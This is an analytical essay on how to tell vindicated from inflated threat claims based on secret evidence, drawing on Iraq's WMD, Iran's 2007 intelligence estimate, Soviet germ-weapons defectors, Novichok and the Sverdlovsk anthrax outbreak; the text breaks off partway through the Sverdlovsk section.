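# What separated vindicated from inflated threat claims based on secret evidence

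## What counts as a vindicated or an inflated threat claim?

A secret-evidence claim is a public warning whose main evidence the audience cannot inspect. Governments sometimes make such claims when they warn that another state is hiding a dangerous weapon. The evidence usually comes from spies, intercepted messages or satellite photographs, and publishing it could expose an agent or prompt the other state to change its codes, so officials tend to publish only the conclusion. Companies that develop artificial intelligence have begun to make such claims too, citing tests they do not fully publish as grounds for concern that their models could help someone make a biological weapon.

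For years Western governments accused the Soviet Union of running a secret germ weapons program in breach of a treaty it had signed, and in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had existed. In 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons, but searchers found none after the invasion. The public could not inspect the main evidence for either claim. Comparing such cases fairly requires precise wording, starting with what each claim asserted.

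### The four parts of a claim

The claim "Iraq has weapons of mass destruction" can mean several things. The British government appointed a Committee of Privy Counsellors, chaired by Lord Butler, to compare prewar intelligence on Iraq with what searchers later found. In its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the committee complained that the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" had come to confuse more than it enlightened, and instead used the list of things that a 1991 UN resolution had ordered Iraq to give up. That list included nuclear weapons and stocks of chemical agent, but also research facilities and missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Someone who found a laboratory and someone who found an arsenal could therefore both say that the claim was true.

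The committee's glossary helps distinguish these meanings. It defines a "programme" as a state allocating people and resources, under some management structure, to develop or produce weapons, and a "capability" as a state having the knowledge, plant and raw materials to produce them if it chose. A state can have either without having any weapons.

A claim about a hidden weapon has four parts, and each can be right or wrong independently of the others. Existence is whether the state has a weapons program, scale is how large the program is, readiness is how close the state is to a usable weapon, and intent is what its leaders plan to do. Suppose an agency warns that a state runs an industrial germ weapons program, has filled bombs and plans to drop them on a neighbor. Years later, inspectors find one laboratory with forty staff and notebooks on growing anthrax, but no bombs and no war plan.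 The agency was right that a program existed but wrong about its scale, readiness and intent, the parts of the claim that would have made the neighbor mobilize.

The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies, separated its judgments into these four parts in *Iran* (2007). Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that makes a nuclear explosion possible.

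| Part | The Council's judgment, November 2007 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Iran had a nuclear weapons program until fall 2003, then halted it | High |
| Existence | Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Scale | Iran had not obtained enough fissile material for one weapon | Moderate to high |
| Readiness | Iran could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon at some point in 2010–2015 | Moderate |
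| Intent | Iran was at least keeping the option open | Moderate to high |
| Intent | Whether Iran then intended to build a weapon | Not known |

The public reaction shows what happens when an audience hears only one part of a claim. The Council opened with the judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. According to the CIA's case study of the episode, *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, this clause caused intense controversy and seemed to undercut both the argument for military action and the campaign for sanctions. President George W. Bush called the language "eye-popping". Yet the Council had explained in a footnote that by "nuclear weapons program" it meant weapon design and covert uranium work, not Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was continuing. The clause concerned whether a weapons program existed,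 and the judgments on readiness and intent a few lines later were much less reassuring.

Iraq was nearly the opposite case. Fox News, in *Raw Data*, reprinted the British committee's conclusion that intelligence on Iraqi purchasing had added to a picture of a regime that still meant to pursue forbidden programs. But the committee also found, in RFE/RL's summary, that Iraq had no significant stocks, if any, of chemical or biological weapons fit for deployment, and no developed plans for using them. So "intent" needs some care, because wanting to have a weapon one day is different from planning to use it.

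### Assigning an outcome

A claim counts as vindicated when later evidence independent of the original source confirms its main point. It counts as inflated when later evidence shows that it was false or greatly overstated in scale, readiness or certainty. It remains unresolved when no evidence accepted by both its makers and its doubters confirms or refutes it.

We apply these labels to the words the public heard, even if the private estimate was more careful. We split those words into their four parts and identify the main point, meaning whatever the speaker based the call for action on. We then look for later evidence from a different source, such as inspectors' findings, captured documents, or an admission by the accused government. If that evidence confirms the main point, the claim counts as vindicated, and we record any lesser part that failed beside the label. If the main point fails,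 or holds only in a much weaker form than the public heard, the claim counts as inflated.

Iraq in 2003 is an easy case under this rule. The American and British governments based their call for war on the claim that Iraq already had weapons of mass destruction. In January 2004 David Kay, who led the search for them, gave up and declared "we were all wrong", as Freedman (2004) recounts in *War in Iraq*. Kay's team could search freely because the country was occupied. Finding nothing counts against a claim only to the extent that searchers could reach the places where the weapons would have been. When a state keeps inspectors out, the claim stays unresolved, however suspicious the refusal looks.

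An agency's later change of mind does not settle whether its original claim was inflated. In 2005, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later, they judged Iran to be less determined than they had thought. The revision is a good reason to doubt the 2005 judgment, but it is not enough to classify that judgment as inflated, because the public could not inspect the evidence for either view.

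### Where the hidden evidence comes from

Five kinds of source recur in these cases, and each bears on some parts of a claim better than on others.

An insider with direct access can come close to settling whether a secret weapons program exists by reporting what they personally saw or did. Its scale is harder to establish because, as the Committee of Privy Counsellors observed, few people who work in such a program see beyond their own part of it.

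A second-hand informant passes on what somebody else saw. The committee pointed out that even a good report from a human source usually reaches analysts second-hand, because a case officer (the official who handles the source) writes up, and sometimes translates, what the informant said. If the informant heard the story from a friend, the report is third- or fourth-hand. Someone may misunderstand a technical detail at each step. The committee urged agencies to ask whether the informant could have known the facts, and whether money or a wish to please had shaped the account.

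Physical samples include residue from a test site, material that has leaked from a plant and, more loosely, documents and equipment. The committee found such evidence often more compelling than the best oral report, because specialists can examine it themselves. But it is harder to get, and people can fake it.

Images are photographs, taken mostly from aircraft and satellites, and intercepts are captured communications. Photographs show buildings, vehicles and missiles, so they help establish whether a threat exists and how large it is. Intercepts can also reveal intent, because they record people talking about their plans. Deception is possible with both, though agencies worry about it less than they do with human sources.

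The last kind is inference, where nobody reports the weapon itself and analysts reason from purchases, construction work or a government's past conduct. The main difficulty is dual use, because the equipment that makes chemical and biological agents differs little from ordinary industrial equipment, and the same purchase could be for either. Inference can also miss a weapon that exists. During the Second World War, Britain's leading rocket expert looked at images of the German V-2 on its test stand and concluded that it could not be a rocket. He knew only solid-fuel rockets, and he was right that the V-2 could not be one, but the Germans had built a liquid-fuel engine.

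Agencies look for independent corroboration, which is further evidence that does not trace back to the first source. The committee warned that two reports can agree without confirming each other.

### Estimates and confidence levels

Governments seldom publish a source's report as it stands. Ministers, and sometimes the public, instead receive an intelligence estimate, which is the agencies' agreed written judgment about something they cannot directly observe. The most formal American version is the National Intelligence Estimate. In the procedure the National Intelligence Council described in 2007, analysts from one or more agencies draft the text, representatives of all the relevant agencies review it line by line, and the clandestine service checks that nobody has withdrawn or seriously questioned the sources. The agency heads then review it. The process normally takes at least several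 months.

The representatives also attach a confidence level to each main judgment. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid answer, though the Council noted that such a judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but too thin or too weakly corroborated to support high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the agencies have serious concerns about the sources. The Council said it uses the phrase "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely event whose consequences would be grave enough to mention.

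Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and confidence describes how good the basis for that estimate is. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, ties words for likelihood to percentages. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. The standards forbid analysts to state confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence Council had done so in 2007, before the rule existed, when it assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some fissile material. A lay reader cannot easily tell from that sentence how worried to be.

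Professionals also have trouble with confidence levels. The National Intelligence University (2024) reported that the agencies disagreed about the criteria for each level and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate". It wrote the paper for internal use around 2019, and the government later released it. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq was among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. So when an official tells the public that the agencies have high confidence, the phrase shows how the agencies rated their own evidence, by standards that have varied between agencies.

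### What a piece of evidence is worth

There is a more exact way to ask what a piece of evidence adds. The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence would appear if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should hold afterwards:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a claim seems 20 percent likely at the start, the odds in its favor are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Suppose a report then arrives of a kind that would turn up three times as often if the claim were true than if it were false. The odds become 3 to 4, which is three chances in seven, or about 43 percent.

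Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such claims, 20 are true and 80 are false. If reports like this one turn up for 60 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, they accompany 12 true claims and 16 false ones. A claim with such a report therefore has a 12 in 28 chance of being true, or 43 percent. The report more than doubles the probability that the claim is true, but the claim is still more likely to be false.

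Evidence can therefore be vivid, hard to obtain and highly classified, yet have almost no value as evidence. If a state would buy the same fermenters for a vaccine plant as for a weapons plant, and would be equally likely to want either, the purchase has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's opinion. Officials who announce a suspicious purchase usually describe what one would expect to see if the claim were true. The public also needs to know how often such purchases happen when there is no weapon, which secrecy tends to hide.

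### Error and exaggeration

An inflated claim need not be dishonest. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, distinguishes officials who misjudge a threat, officials who sincerely believe it is huge and emphasize it to prompt action, and officials who knowingly exaggerate. She reserves the term "threat inflation" for the last group, but acknowledges that sincere emphasis and knowing exaggeration are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intent.

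The later outcome doesn't show whether someone exaggerated the evidence. An analyst who honestly puts each of many claims at 80 percent will be wrong about one in five of them, and outsiders will see no difference between those errors and the errors of an analyst who stretched the evidence. An official may also overstate a weak case and turn out to be right, in which case the claim is vindicated even though the official misrepresented the evidence.

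People who agree that the threat claims about Iraq were wrong still disagree about why. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, blamed senior officials rather than mistakes by US intelligence agencies, arguing that the officials picked assessments for their political usefulness. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) traced the failure to both bad intelligence and misuse of it, and added that the agencies had misrepresented their own findings. Britain's Butler committee found no deliberate distortion by politicians, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, but the committee was judging the British government, not the American one. Freedman cites an international poll in which huge majorities assumed that both governments had lied, while opinion within the two countries split evenly.

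The record of how officials handled the evidence at the time can separate error from exaggeration. Kaufmann offers four signs of inflation: claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible; worst-case assertions on a series of loosely related questions; a lower standard of proof for alarming reports than for reassuring ones; and circular reasoning, as when officials inferred Iraq's weapons from its hostility and its hostility from its weapons. An outsider can sometimes spot circular reasoning in a speech, but generally needs access to the files to detect a lower standard of proof.

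The Carnegie Endowment compared the secret October 2002 estimate on Iraq, since partly declassified, with the version that the CIA published a week before Congress voted on the use of force. The public version dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, so an opinion that Iraq had some biological agents became a statement of fact. It also omitted the box of confidence levels and the dissents of the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau. This is strong evidence that the public heard more certainty than the agencies had expressed, and it would be so even if searchers had later found the weapons. It does not establish the motive, because some of the cuts made the public version milder. For example, the CIA left out the judgments that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered germ agents and had added much of its chemical stock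 within the past year.

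## Why did Soviet weapons defectors prove right?

Three men who had worked on secret Soviet weapons described them to outsiders between 1989 and 1992. Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek told British and American officials about germ weapons, and Vil Mirzayanov told the public about a new class of nerve agents. Later evidence confirmed the main point of each account. One explanation is that people with firsthand knowledge of a program are good sources. Another is that the Soviet Union collapsed, which let outsiders check what these men had said. If so, we know much less about how reliable insiders are when their governments are still standing.

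### Two insiders at Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. A few months earlier, its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their existing germ weapons program, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a statement submitted to the US House of Representatives. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, officially a state pharmaceutical agency. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites. It puts the agency's staff at 50,000 or more, with another 15,000 in the Defense Ministry's own germ weapons facilities. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas also give a total of 65,000 in their 2012 history of the program, according to *The Soviet Biological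 Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly. The figures may match only because they share a source.

Officially, few of these people knew what their work was for. CISSM (2013), a set of slides on the program from the University of Maryland center where Leitenberg works, describes three levels of knowledge. Local people heard that an institute did civilian research, and staff with some clearance heard that the research was defensive. Only a third group learned that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, that group had 30 people. But Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, scoffed at the idea that anyone but a child could have failed to understand the purpose.

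Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, one of the network's four major research centers. In October 1989, while visiting France, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. The British flew him to England and questioned him for several years (Zilinskas, 2006, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*). The public did not learn his name until 1994. As a director, he had direct access to what his own institute did and for whom. He also described the size and ambition of the whole Biopreparat network and told his questioners that it was engineering new disease agents. He knew about the wider network partly through colleagues.

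His account went well beyond what Western governments had believed. They had suspected a treaty breach since an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979. But Davis writes that they had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets on the subject after the United States gave up its own germ weapons in 1969, and in 1979 a senior British official called any such threat "nebulous". Davis says technical experts did not persuade their own governments that the Soviet program was real and important until 1989–1991. He thought governments had neglected the danger, so he had reason to draw the contrast sharply.

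Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, held a higher post than Pasechnik. He was an army colonel who had run one of the largest production plants before he became first deputy chief of Biopreparat in 1988. He left for the United States in 1992. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek and Handelman (1999) write that he supervised weapons tests on animals through the 1980s and attended weekly meetings at army headquarters, the Kremlin or the institutes. They put the Soviet stockpile at hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. They also write that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the program, but this understates Pasechnik's contribution, since the CIA had already written a ten-page summary of what Pasechnik told the British. Alibek added knowledge of headquarters and production. Davis writes that after Alibek defected, Britain and the United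 States were certain enough of ongoing offensive work to challenge the new Russian government openly.

Alibek's account independently corroborated Pasechnik's wherever each man described work he had done himself. It was weaker corroboration where both were repeating what military officers had told them. Zilinskas found that Biopreparat scientists learned much of what they knew about the military side by talking to those officers.

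### The protest and the admission

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest. They said they had information that the Soviet Union had a large, secret germ weapons program. Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, took detailed notes, which Hoffman (2010) published with other Soviet papers in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Leitenberg's statement to Congress dates the protest to mid-March, but the Soviet papers point to May.

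The two governments wanted to settle the matter quietly. President George H. W. Bush had not raised it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta the previous December, and in 1990 the public heard almost nothing of it. The charge was not yet fully a secret-evidence claim, because it was made to another government rather than to the public. The accusers had no voters or legislators to win over, so they lacked one common reason to exaggerate.

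The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry on the Politburo (the Communist Party's top committee), sent Gorbachev a secret letter about the program. The letter is partly dishonest. Hoffman calls it a very selective account and takes it as proof that Soviet officials lied to one another as well as to the world, and according to Leitenberg's slides, Zaikov claimed the Americans were doing the same. Yet Zaikov admitted that by 1985 the Defense Ministry had twelve "recipes" for germ weapons and the means to use them. He had good reason to make the program look small, so what he admitted is a minimum. He was also writing privately to Gorbachev and had nothing to gain from inventing a treaty violation.

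Soviet officials continued their denials in public and in diplomacy. James Baker, the US secretary of state, raised the matter during a car ride outside Moscow on 17 May with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who said he did not think it could be true. On 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons," reading from talking points that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which British and American leaders or diplomats pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze. According to the CISSM account, when Alibek brought a draft of the Soviet reply to the foreign ministry, the deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, said he knew that none of it was true.

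A denial of this kind is almost no evidence, because a guilty government would have denied the charge just as an innocent one would. Leitenberg holds that the Politburo papers prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew. Hoffman is more careful, saying that Gorbachev's role before Zaikov's letter is unclear and that the letter gave him some of the details.

After long negotiations, a joint British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, under heavy secrecy. Fifteen months had passed since Pasechnik defected, and much of the most telling evidence was gone. Politburo papers from November 1986 already discuss destroying the stockpile while keeping the rest of the program, and Leitenberg dates the start of the destruction to late 1989. Between 1989 and 1991 the military also removed the machines that filled the weapons. The hosts kept lying about what the visitors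 were seeing, yet according to Hoffman the visitors left more suspicious than before. Their suspicion is some evidence, because experts are harder to mislead inside a building than on paper, but at that point neither the public nor the Soviet government accepted the charge.

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991 and Boris Yeltsin took over in the Kremlin, the United States forced him into what Leitenberg calls a "public admission" that an offensive program had existed and had lasted until March 1992. Yeltsin decreed the program's end in April 1992. That September, after further defections, Russia signed a statement with Britain and the United States in which it admitted the violation and promised access to military sites. CISSM (2019) calls this the only time a superpower has admitted to total violation of an arms control treaty made since the Second World War.

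Yeltsin's admission may be less independent of the defectors than it looks. At the end of 1991 the Americans gave his foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, a CIA memorandum. Earlier versions, which they had given to the Soviets, summarized what Pasechnik had told the British. If Yeltsin had only repeated the memorandum, his admission would have been circular reporting. But he also had a good report from one of his own deputies, and in January 1992 the generals who ran the program advised him to continue it, which they could hardly have done if it did not exist. Senior Russian officials have since gone back to saying that the program was purely defensive, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The claim remains settled despite this reversal, because the strongest evidence is in papers that Soviet officials wrote for one another.

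### A factory in Kazakhstan and papers from the Kremlin

After 1991, the Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk belonged to newly independent Kazakhstan, which had no reason to guard Moscow's secret, and Americans visited the plant in 1995. Hoffman's page of documents includes a photograph of the interior, courtesy of Andy Weber, an American official, with a caption describing a factory prepared to make tons of anthrax if Moscow ordered it. The CISSM slides show a 20,000-liter fermentation tank there. Drug makers use large tanks too, but Alibek had named the plant as a weapons factory before any outsider could walk around it, which makes the tank stronger evidence. So does Leitenberg's account that seven or eight plants stood ready to make thousands of tons of germ agent within a year of an order. The Soviet open-air test site, an island in the Aral Sea, also ended up outside Russia, divided between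 Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that in October 2001 the United States agreed to spend up to $6 million on dismantling former weapons facilities in Uzbekistan and destroying any germs left on the island.

The Kremlin papers, now at the Hoover Institution in California, came from Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who had kept records on arms control and the defense industry. Two sets bear directly on Pasechnik's account. The first shows the hurried response to his defection. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry circulated a draft proposing to exchange some information with the Americans. Five days later the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that any exchange would contradict the standing claim that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the wording the next day, and two party officials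 wrote that Karpov had had no right to circulate the draft. The second set, from July 1990, contains the drafts of Shevardnadze's denial.

No one wrote these papers to persuade the West, and Pasechnik did not help write them. Several predate the British and American protest. They are the best independent corroboration in the case, though they are selective, like Zaikov's letter, and leave out most of the military side. Zilinskas (2016) notes that the military's records of the program remain secret and that no officer who ran it has described it honestly.

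### What Alibek got wrong

Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former weapons scientists over more than a decade and treated Alibek as one witness among many. The historian Alex Wellerstein heard Leitenberg answer a question about Alibek at a 2012 talk and noted the reply in *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012) as "some of Alibek is right, some is not". Alibek's claims form a pattern when sorted by what he could have seen.

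| Claim | Could he have seen it? | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat was a cover for germ weapons | Yes, he was its second in command | Yeltsin and the Soviet papers confirm it |
| Hundreds of tons of anthrax in the stockpile | Partly, he oversaw production | Leitenberg reports output on that scale for some agents, but how far this is independent of Alibek is unclear |
| SS-18 missiles were to carry germs | He attended a planning meeting | Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead |
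| Soviet forces spread tularemia at Stalingrad in 1942 | No, it predates his birth | Leitenberg calls the allegation spurious |
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003 | No | Searchers found none |

The missile claim is the most serious error, or at least the most disputed. *Biohazard*, by Alibek and Handelman, opens its first chapter with it. In the winter of 1988, they write, a general at army headquarters told Alibek, with three colonels present, that the leadership had decided to arm giant SS-18 intercontinental missiles with disease agents. By their account, nobody had considered using the SS-18 this way before. Alibek worked out how long production would take, and New York and other American cities came up as targets in later meetings.

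Leitenberg rejects most of this. In the slides he says that the SS-18 work started in the 1970s, stalled and was never finished, so Alibek was wrong to call it new in 1988. He also says that the claim does not appear in the records of Alibek's debriefings and that US intelligence does not believe such a weapon existed. He allows for one test with an older missile, the SS-11, between 1974 and 1979. The government has not published the debriefings, so readers have to take his word on them. If he is right, the claim appeared only after the debriefings had ended and Alibek had begun writing for a large public.

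Davis, writing in the same year as *Biohazard*, said that missiles with plague warheads were available for launch "even before 1985" and that the SS-11 and SS-18 had been "mentioned in this connection". This is weak independent confirmation of Alibek's story, because Davis gives no source, his date does not fit Alibek's account of a decision in 1988, and his wording suggests he was repeating something he had heard.

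By his own account, Alibek saw a meeting. He writes that he had never met anyone from the colonels' unit before and that Biopreparat paid little attention to how the military would deliver its products. He therefore had first-hand knowledge of a plan but, at best, second-hand knowledge of the weapon. Readers took his account as evidence of readiness, though it was at most evidence of intent.

Without a missile, it is hard to say what the program was for. Leitenberg told Congress that the existing delivery systems could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, and concluded that the targets must have been Europe, NATO forces and China. According to Wellerstein's notes, Leitenberg had said two years earlier that the Soviets apparently were not planning to use the weapons on China either. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that his book with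 Zilinskas also considers whether the weapons were meant for sabotage or terrorism. The program's existence and scale are therefore settled and its readiness is partly settled, but its intent is unresolved.

Alibek later earned his living from the danger he described, as a biodefense researcher and adviser in the United States. By his own count, he helped win about $28 million in federal grants and contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*. Kenneth Bernard, who advised President George W. Bush on biodefense, told the paper that Alibek had had "a substantial and profound effect". Alibek did much to raise concern about smallpox in particular. But Leitenberg argued, in work that the Carnegie Endowment (2006) summarized, that neither the American nor the Soviet program had ever made the kind of smallpox weapon that US emergency exercises assumed.

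The money is too simple an explanation. It came after the 1992 debriefings, so it cannot have shaped his first descriptions to American officials, which they still value. Whether the money shaped his later claims is harder to judge. He said in 2003 that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but so did people who earned nothing from saying it. He had no access to Iraq's laboratories, and listeners gave his opinion more weight because he had been right about the Soviet laboratories where he had worked.

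### Mirzayanov and the nerve agents

Mirzayanov had worked in the Soviet chemical weapons complex. In 1992, while still living in Russia, he disclosed that the complex had developed a new class of nerve agents, which became known as Novichok. His claim was harder to corroborate than the claims about germ weapons because Russia published no papers on the program, and Russian law discouraged colleagues from backing him up by punishing people who reveal secret programs from before 1992.

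For a quarter of a century, no outsider could settle whether Novichoks existed. The body best placed to judge was the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the treaty banning such weapons. Its scientific advisers reviewed the agents in April 2011, after Mirzayanov had published their structures in a book, and found no confirmation, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. An OPCW paper records their view that they had "insufficient information" to say whether the agents existed. That was a sound answer, because the evidence came from one former insider and the government that could have confirmed it did not want to.

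On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok agent and asked the OPCW to check. The OPCW sent samples to outside laboratories, whose names it keeps secret, as The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* explains, and they confirmed the British identification. The OPCW released a summary on 12 April and presented the full, classified report to its governing council on 18 April, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). The public therefore had to take part of the confirmation on trust, but Russia was represented at the council and could examine the full case.

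In a memo to the council, Russia argued that Mirzayanov had only provided technical support at his institute and had no real knowledge, citing the lack of formulas in his first large book, according to TASS's *Former Soviet chemist linked Novichok with Russia for political reasons*. This is weak evidence because a man who fears prosecution has good reason to leave formulas out of a book, and he published structures later. In the version of the memo on the OPCW website, Russia also concedes that chemicals of this kind were already known in the early 1990s, though it credits Czech scientists with the published work.

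The Salisbury poisoning confirms that the class of agents Mirzayanov described exists and works as a weapon. If he had invented the class, it would be extraordinary for a chemical from it to turn up in a poisoned man's blood twenty-six years later, unless someone had made it from his book, and even then the agents would be real. The poisoning doesn't show that the Soviet Union developed them, because laboratories can identify a substance without showing who first made it, and the inspectorate did not name a country. The evidence for Soviet origin is Mirzayanov's account and the general acceptance it has won since. For example, a recent review, *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*, lists the series as a Soviet development in a single sentence.

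### Reliable insiders, or a state that fell?

Direct access clearly mattered. What Pasechnik and Alibek said about their own organization held up, and Alibek made more errors on subjects further from his own work. But other human sources on the same subject have done worse. During the Second World War, German intelligence officers questioned captured Soviet soldiers who had worked in military facilities. Zilinskas (2016) judges that some of what the officers learned was wrong but much of it was worthwhile. The officers placed one institute near Moscow when it was in Saratov, about 750 kilometers away.

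Moscow's own secret sources on the American side misled it. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information to Soviet intelligence, and after President Nixon ended the American germ weapons program in 1969, they used a double agent to suggest that it was continuing in secret. Soviet agencies never found a site where this work could be happening, because there was none. The book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas raises the possibility that the deception led Moscow to expand its anthrax program, while Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that it had not affected the decision to break the treaty. To Soviet analysts, a planted agent's report would have looked much like a genuine one, and they could not inspect American laboratories to check.

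Western officials did eventually visit Soviet weapons sites, which supports the second explanation. By the end of 1991, they had Pasechnik's testimony, had made a round of site visits and had confronted the Soviet government more than a dozen times, but it still denied everything. The decisive evidence came after the Soviet Union collapsed, from an admission by Russia's new president, a factory in independent Kazakhstan, an official's private papers, and scientists who were free enough to talk. Western aid programs for converting Biopreparat and Agriculture Ministry sites to civilian work gave outsiders regular access to them.

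The defectors' reports were true before the Soviet Union collapsed. Zaikov wrote to Gorbachev nineteen months before the country dissolved, and his letter would have been just as incriminating had it stayed secret. The collapse let the rest of us learn that Pasechnik was right, but he was right because he had access to the program. These cases are good evidence that insiders describe their own work accurately when they have little reason to lie about it. They cannot show how often insiders in general are right, because an insider who gave a false account of a program that stayed closed would seldom be caught.

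Mirzayanov's case shows that outsiders can check a claim without the government falling first. Russia never opened its chemical weapons files, and outsiders instead got a sample from a poisoning in an English town. But nobody could have planned on an attack, and waiting for one is a poor way to verify a claim.

The unsettled claims about the Soviet program mostly concern sites that inspectors and defectors could not get into. Russian negotiators weakened the 1992 agreement on visits to military sites by arguing over definitions and demanding access to American military laboratories abroad, and the talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg addressed Congress in 2014, the three main Defense Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Biopreparat's insiders could say little about them, and no one from the military side has spoken truthfully in public. American governments have kept questioning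 whether Russia complies with the treaty, and Leitenberg says there is no way to know whether the laboratories continue offensive work.

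## Why did some 1980s charges against Moscow hold up and others fail?

During the 1980s the Reagan administration pressed four accusations against the Soviet Union based on largely secret evidence. It said that a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk had leaked anthrax, that Soviet allies were spraying poison on villagers in Southeast Asia, that a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia broke the treaty on missile defenses, and that some underground nuclear tests had probably exceeded an agreed limit. Later evidence confirmed the charges about the laboratory and the radar. The poison charge did not hold up, and the nuclear test charge rested largely on a misreading of seismic data.

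The same administration made all four charges against the same adversary, so political motive cannot explain much of the difference in outcome. The evidence, however, ranged from hearsay to satellite photographs. The comparison is imperfect because the Carter administration had first raised the Sverdlovsk charge in March 1980, and separate agencies did the technical work on each charge.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

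According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), the Sverdlovsk story reached the West as a rumor in October 1979, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported, without details, that a germ accident had killed thousands. Early in 1980 the newspaper named Sverdlovsk and described an explosion at a secret military site there in April 1979. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepts from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov.

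In October 1979, CIA analysts judged that an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths was too thin a basis for blaming a store of germ weapons. In 1980 they called the evidence for a leak circumstantial but "compelling", partly because the Soviets seemed to have relied almost entirely on soldiers to deal with the outbreak. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from animals with anthrax, a disease native to the region.

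The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on germ weapons, to examine the evidence. Few outsiders see such files. Meselson doubted what he read. Most of the sources were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. Analysts said the deaths had continued for nearly two months because people had first breathed in spores and later eaten contaminated meat, but Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in the reports and took this as a sign that the sources did not know what they were describing. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April also said he had noticed nothing unusual.

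Soviet officials invited Meselson to Moscow in August 1986 to meet doctors who had treated the patients. An American scientist went to Moscow that October with a National Academy of Sciences committee and wrote a memo titled *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (1986). The scientist found the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and the émigré testimony mostly hearsay, but added that a natural explanation for the epidemic would not ease the main American concern that the Soviets were still doing secret military work on germ weapons.

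In April 1988 three of the Soviet doctors toured the United States with autopsy photographs. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths. Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called the account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. In an editorial in the same issue, the Federation of American Scientists called the evidence for both the Sverdlovsk charge and the Southeast Asia poison charge "largely discredited". In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

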